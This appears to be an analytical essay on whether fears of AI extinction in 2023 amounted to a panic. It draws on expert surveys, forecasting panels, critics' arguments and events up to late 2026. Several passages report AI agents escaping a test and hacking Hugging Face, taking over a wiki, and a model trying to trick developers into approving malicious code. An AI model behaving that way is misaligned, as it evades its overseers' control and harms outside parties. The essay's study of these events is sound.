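Forecasters have since become better at predicting AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked forecasts for five tests of skill at AI research and found that the median forecast was mostly right. Epoch describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040 and feared that it could have horrible consequences. If alarm had distorted their judgement, they should have overestimated AI's abilities.

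In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that comes close to the ideal design because it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

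About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent moved up and 11 per cent moved down by more than that. We would expect changes in both directions if people were responding to evidence, each in their own way. But the question was about AI's importance, which could be good or bad, so the answers are only indirect evidence about fear.

In the same round, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are much later than Metaculus's, partly because the panel's demanding definition requires a system to outperform very good professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The panel may also be underestimating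 the pace of progress. The experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the round closed.

A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and members of the public 35 per cent. As in earlier polls of Americans, people who knew more about AI were more worried.

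The experts' median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. This supports the suspicion that researchers updated too little in 2023, since experts who think rapid progress is five times as dangerous should worry more when they learn that progress is rapid. These figures can't be compared with the tournament's 3 per cent to tell whether experts became more worried after 2022, because that estimate was for extinction.

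### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most people who answered had carefully analyzed the risk.

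His first complaint is correct about the question on extremely bad outcomes, but the questions that mention extinction directly do not include that assumption. A researcher who thought such machines impossible could answer zero to those, and the medians were still 5 and 10 per cent. But naming a danger can make it seem more likely, as YouGov found with nuclear weapons. The researchers seem to have made a similar mistake, because in both years they gave higher estimates for extinction through loss of control over AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, which includes it. In 2022 AI Impacts thought this could be chance. The much larger samples of 2023 make that unlikely, since the means differed by 3.2 points with a margin of error of about 2.3.

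Other changes of wording have also had large effects. In 2023, the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job were 69 years apart, though they should be close together. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), cites a 2023 experiment in which the institute asked people about the risk of extinction. The median was 5 per cent among people who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among those who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

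Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods that, as far as she knows, this effect has appeared only once, among people who were not AI researchers. She argues that someone who means one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. These are good replies, but 5 per cent is still not a measurement of the danger, and Grace herself says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

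Dietterich's criticism is a much weaker objection to the comparison between the two years. A leading question biases answers in the same direction each time, so if researchers had become much more afraid, they should have given a higher number in 2023 when asked the same question.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is fair, and Grace concedes a related problem. The questions covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and nobody knows which most respondents had in mind. A headline about a 5 per cent chance of extinction may therefore overstate what the researchers meant.

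### The researchers who did not answer

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 1,560 people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. They were 58 per cent of those who answered the question, but only 8 per cent of those AI Impacts reached. Anyone who says that most AI researchers see such a risk is assuming that the 85 per cent who did not respond think much like those who did.

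Self-selection can distort survey results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a public event about AI risk at Harvard University answered nearly the same extinction question. Even before the event, their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

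AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by writing to every author individually and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. Of those who started the survey, 95 per cent finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. This is the best evidence against the bias, because these respondents were unlikely to have taken part out of fear of such machines.

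Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, correctly suspected that junior people were more likely to reply to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average invitee. But the survey shows that this made little difference, since 59 per cent of these authors gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48 per cent, among people with 20 or more years in their field. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and more replies from machine-learning researchers would not fix that.

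Critics also point out that some of the group's money came from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. The data and question wording are published, so critics can check the work themselves, which is more useful than either side's account of the group's motives.

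### Whether the experts copied one another

Researchers answered the second survey after hearing about a year of warnings from famous colleagues. Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety were among the respondents. Their own answers could not shift the median of thousands of responses, but their public warnings might have shifted it by influencing other respondents.

If a cascade of belief about extinction had spread among experts in 2023, their estimates of extinction risk should have risen, because the most famous warning was about extinction. Those estimates did not change. The answers were also anonymous, so nobody had to sound worried to please colleagues. In the tournament, four months of argument failed to bring participants' views closer together. Taken together, this evidence makes such a cascade rather unlikely.

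A cascade about dates is harder to rule out. Many newspapers that May reported Hinton's new estimate of when machines might outsmart people, and some researchers may have moved their own dates closer because he had. Metaculus users can usually see the current median when they make a forecast, so they influence each other too. Some studies encourage this influence on purpose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts. Participants in a Delphi study typically see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider their own. This can correct mistakes, but it also makes the experts' final answers less independent.

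## What has happened since 2023

Enough time has passed since the Bletchley summit to check some predictions from 2023. Critics expected the alarm to fade, several experts thought language models were close to their limits, and a few of the people who warned of disaster gave dates for it.

### The 2024 backlash

Weiss-Blatt ended her review of 2023 by correctly predicting a backlash. In Techdirt's *2024*, she describes how the AI panic peaked and then fell that year. Campaigners began the year by asking for stricter measures than before. One proposal called for a twenty-year pause, while the Future of Life Institute had wanted six months. Other groups wanted to restrict any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The Center for AI Safety had earlier proposed banning open models (those anyone can download) trained with more than 10²³ operations.

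Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each fragment of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments, therefore needed about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²³

operations, and the ban would have covered it. Llama 2 has caused no catastrophe, so the limit was too low, as Weiss-Blatt says. But someone who sets a safety limit without knowing where the danger starts should expect most things just above it to be harmless. The failure of this limit is much weaker evidence against the worry behind it.

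Her two main examples are laws. The European Union's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, later said they had perhaps set the regulatory bar too high. Most of the act concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, so his regret has little to do with the risk of human extinction.

Governor Newsom vetoed the other law, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that gave campaigners part of what they wanted by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

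Opinion in Washington changed more clearly. A bipartisan House task force found little evidence for restricting open models, and Donald Trump chose officials who put growth first. Americans' concern about extinction from AI also fell in 2024, though it later recovered. If events had stopped in December 2024, "attention bubble" would have described the whole episode well.

### The wave of September 2026

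On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied within hours that Coxon was right. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He thought the risk from current models was low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for a superintelligence.

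*An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's announcement had 104 million views by the next day. Members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slowdown within nine hours on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed that development needed to slow down. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

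The extinction statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in 2023 did not commit them to any action, but endorsing a slowdown could hurt them considerably if they carry it out. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the warnings were a bid to capture regulators or an "election-season psyop". The dare is a fair test of sincerity, although a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to wait for a law that binds everyone.

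### The panic charge returns

Many critics again used the word "panic", as they had in 2023. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, accused the press of hysteria over claims without evidence, but accepted that the fear of automated hacking was genuine. Hammer (2026), in *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*, found it unusual for an industry's leaders to encourage panic about their own product.

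*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) is mainly about regulation. Lind thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers, and that governments should regulate its uses in medicine, defence and other sectors separately because there is no single thing called AI. This approach is sensible for a faulty medical program but works less well for the danger Coxon described, since most existing laws punish a company after it has done harm, and nobody could prosecute one after an extinction.

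The science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he complained that interviewers never asked how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of 10 per cent, which seemed to him to have no basis. Journalists should have asked. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote of "the current panic" and argued that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate for years.

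Natasha Lennard and Gary Marcus made related arguments without relying on the idea of panic. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that it hardly matters what the executives believe. She says their warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, and that talk of the apocalypse was a convenient way to avoid both subjects. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks that the companies' staff believe what they say, but that a decade of such talk has mostly made the companies richer.

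Separately from the sales-pitch argument, Marcus objected that he has never seen a good explanation of how a superintelligent machine would kill every last person, even if it wanted to take over. He is right that killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. But his objection applies less to a permanent loss of human control, which would also be an existential catastrophe, even though people would survive.

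Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) repeated the 2023 explanation that the warnings were marketing. That explanation fits that week's events rather badly. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings, and OpenAI postponed its share sale. Companies might still gain later from rules that keep out smaller competitors, as Sacks suspected.

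### What set off the second wave

Ball asked why Coxon's announcement had such an effect when Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had issued similar warnings for years. One reason is that AI systems had recently misbehaved in public. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. TechSpot lists two more incidents: OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and an Anthropic model tried to trick real software developers into approving malicious code during a security test.

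All this evidence was available before Coxon resigned, and he added only testimony about what his colleagues believed. The delay looks like the threshold effect in the example of the hundred researchers, where small changes in belief build up until many people speak at once. Ball suggests the announcement was a final straw.

News coverage then prompted more coverage, as in Vasterman's news waves. A week after Coxon, *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai had left with a warning of his own. In an ordinary month, few people outside the industry would have heard of his departure.

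The events of 2026 lend some support to the moral panic reading, because the companies and their leaders were by then much more plausible folk devils than in 2023. But the 2026 wave produced no consensus. Critics attacked the warnings at once, and Trump promised on 19 September to "cherish" the industry and rely on existing courts.

Downs's attention cycle explains why interest dropped in 2024, but he expected a faded problem to get only occasional attention, and AI risk came back with the four largest laboratories asking for a slowdown. Ungar's account of risk disputes fits this return better, since he expected that an accident or discovery could revive such fears at any time. New evidence explains why the second wave came in 2026, and feedback among journalists and social media users explains much of its size. The wave is only three months old, so it is too early to say how much concern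 will remain when coverage falls.

### Claims that language models were near their limits

In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he saw many reasons to think GPT technology had plateaued. He expected GPT-5 to be little better than GPT-4, but said he might be wrong.

Yann LeCun gave a mathematical reason for doubt in his talks that spring. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the chance that an answer of *n* fragments is correct is

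(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With one error in every 10,000 fragments, an answer of 1,000 fragments would be correct 90 per cent of the time. A task that needed 100,000 fragments would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct, so long pieces of work would be practically impossible.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model can never recover from a mistake. If the model notices and corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of completing the longer task returns to 90 per cent. Developers have since trained models to check their work and try again, and the models now complete very long tasks.

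Britain's AI Security Institute has tested this directly by building simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted weakness. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, and the speed of progress surprised the institute.

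The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. A real attack on a well-guarded company would be harder. Even so, people who thought in 2023 that the technology had plateaued would not have expected this result.

Progress also seems to have sped up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out how uncertain the estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops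 to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even the lowest estimate is above 1, whereas progress would be slowing down if the technology were near its limits.

Some sceptics made accurate predictions over a shorter period. Early in 2024, Marcus predicted that the year would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, price wars, no huge advance and no fix for chatbots' false statements. He was mostly right. But people who took this lull as a sign that AI had reached its limit were proved wrong within two years.

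These results are about what AI can do, which is only half of the argument for worrying. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The Hugging Face incident comes closer to the other half, whether people can keep such systems under control. Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster, but OpenAI's agents, without being alive, pursued a goal in a way their developers had not wanted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, blames the developers, who had turned off the safeguards against hacking, accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched it off if they had been paying attention.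 Her explanation is convincing but not very reassuring, because people who worry about losing control of AI expect developers to make mistakes like these.

### Warnings with dates

The best-known warnings of 2023 gave either no date or one that is still years away, but the dates given in two others have passed. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that within two years models could be capable enough to create threats that would kill many people. In July Amodei told the United States Senate that in two to three years AI might fill in the missing steps for large biological attacks, enabling many more people to carry one out.

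| Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford: models able to create threats that kill many people | Mid-2025 | No known mass deaths of this kind |
| Amodei: models able to fill in the missing steps for a biological attack | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | No known attack, but developers could not rule out the ability |
| Gates: GPT-5 little better than GPT-4 | GPT-5's release, August 2025 | Wrong, especially for mathematics and programming |
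| Weiss-Blatt: a backlash against the warnings | End of 2024 | Right, but the alarm returned in 2026 |
| Hinton: machines may outsmart people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |

Clifford and Amodei were both talking about what AI models would be able to do. Newspapers reported Clifford's remark as a warning that AI could kill many humans within two years, and if it was a forecast of deaths, it was wrong. Amodei's forecast of what models could do was fairly accurate. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out, from its tests, that the model would help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons. The safeguards may be one reason no attack has followed, or perhaps nobody with the necessary skills has tried.

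Critics can fairly object that a forecast that something "could" happen is almost impossible to prove wrong. Amodei's warning about the internet has the same fault. If the agents have not taken over when the six months end in March 2027, he can say he gave the earliest date rather than the most likely one. A stated probability would have made both warnings much more useful.

Some predictions about AI's more immediate harms also failed. Many people feared that fake videos and articles made with AI would distort the 2024 elections. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI-made content had accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections that year. A poor record on one AI danger is therefore no reason to dismiss people who worry about another. If it were, critics of the extinction warnings would have to dismiss some of their own allies.

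### Revenue, borrowing and the hype cycle

Gartner put generative AI at the "peak of inflated expectations" in August 2023, just past the peak in 2024, and in the "trough of disillusionment" in 2025. The firm noted that companies spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, but fewer than 30 per cent of the managers in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return.

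Sales rose even as the curve fell. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion at the end of 2023. By the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although it had hardly grown in two months. A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bureau's figure was below 4 per cent in the autumn of 2023, but the bureau has since broadened its question, which accounts for part of the rise.

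Alarm fell in 2024 but came back stronger in 2026, along with much more capable models, so the fears did not follow the curve either. A chief executive can be right to be disappointed in AI while a researcher is right to be frightened of it, because a company may fail to make money from a technology that is advancing quickly.

Investors may nevertheless have paid too much. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud-computing companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips.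 If the AI company gets into trouble, the chipmaker can lose both its investment and a customer.

A crash would show that investors had overestimated profits, but not necessarily that they had overestimated the technology. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways still transformed the country. If five companies each built a model that could break into almost any network, competition might force them to sell access at little more than cost. Their shareholders would lose heavily, but the models would be just as dangerous.

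The reason for a crash would matter, though. If customers left because the models could not do what the companies had promised, the people who feared those abilities would also have been wrong. Any crash would also leave less money for training new models. That would probably delay the most dangerous ones, so people should then lower their estimates of the risk over the next few years.

### The institutions of 2023

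Most of the public bodies that governments set up in 2023 still exist, usually under another name. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The United States founded a similar institute in November 2023, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It still tests models. But Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

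The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has become a regular publication. Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but their focus shifted. The AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi both gave much more time to investment and economic benefits than Bletchley had.

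The British institute's work is more informative than its survival. The institute built harder simulated networks, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, after a model beat its first one in April 2026. It also gave successive models the same test, which showed that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The institute is following the evidence and breaking the cycle Orben described, in which researchers start again with every new technology.

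In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". This supports the critics who doubted that OpenAI would make sacrifices for the danger it had warned about. Leike left because he thought the company was taking that danger too lightly, so the episode does not support the idea that the danger was invented.

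### Judging 2023 with hindsight

Whether a belief was justified depends on the evidence people had when they formed it. Nobody in 2023 could have known about the Hugging Face incident or the British tests. Those events can change what people should think now, but they cannot change whether a judgement made in 2023 was careful.

Suppose a reader in 2023 put the chance that human-level AI would end in catastrophe at 10 per cent. If the reader thinks incidents like the one at Hugging Face are twice as likely if developers cannot control such systems as if they can, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18 per cent. A reader who agrees with Mitchell that the Hugging Face incident was ordinary carelessness might think such incidents only 1.2 times as likely and arrive at 12 per cent. Both are estimates for 2026, and neither shows whether 10 per cent was right in 2023. The lack of a catastrophe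 since then doesn't show it either, because three years without one are almost as likely with a small risk as with none.

Hindsight is more useful for checking people's reasons. LeCun's formula assumed that models could not recover from their mistakes, but they have since learned to. Bengio became worried because systems like ChatGPT had improved faster than he expected, and they have kept improving. Someone who worried for Bengio's reason had better grounds than someone who worried because a chatbot had told a journalist to leave his wife, even if both settled on the same probability.
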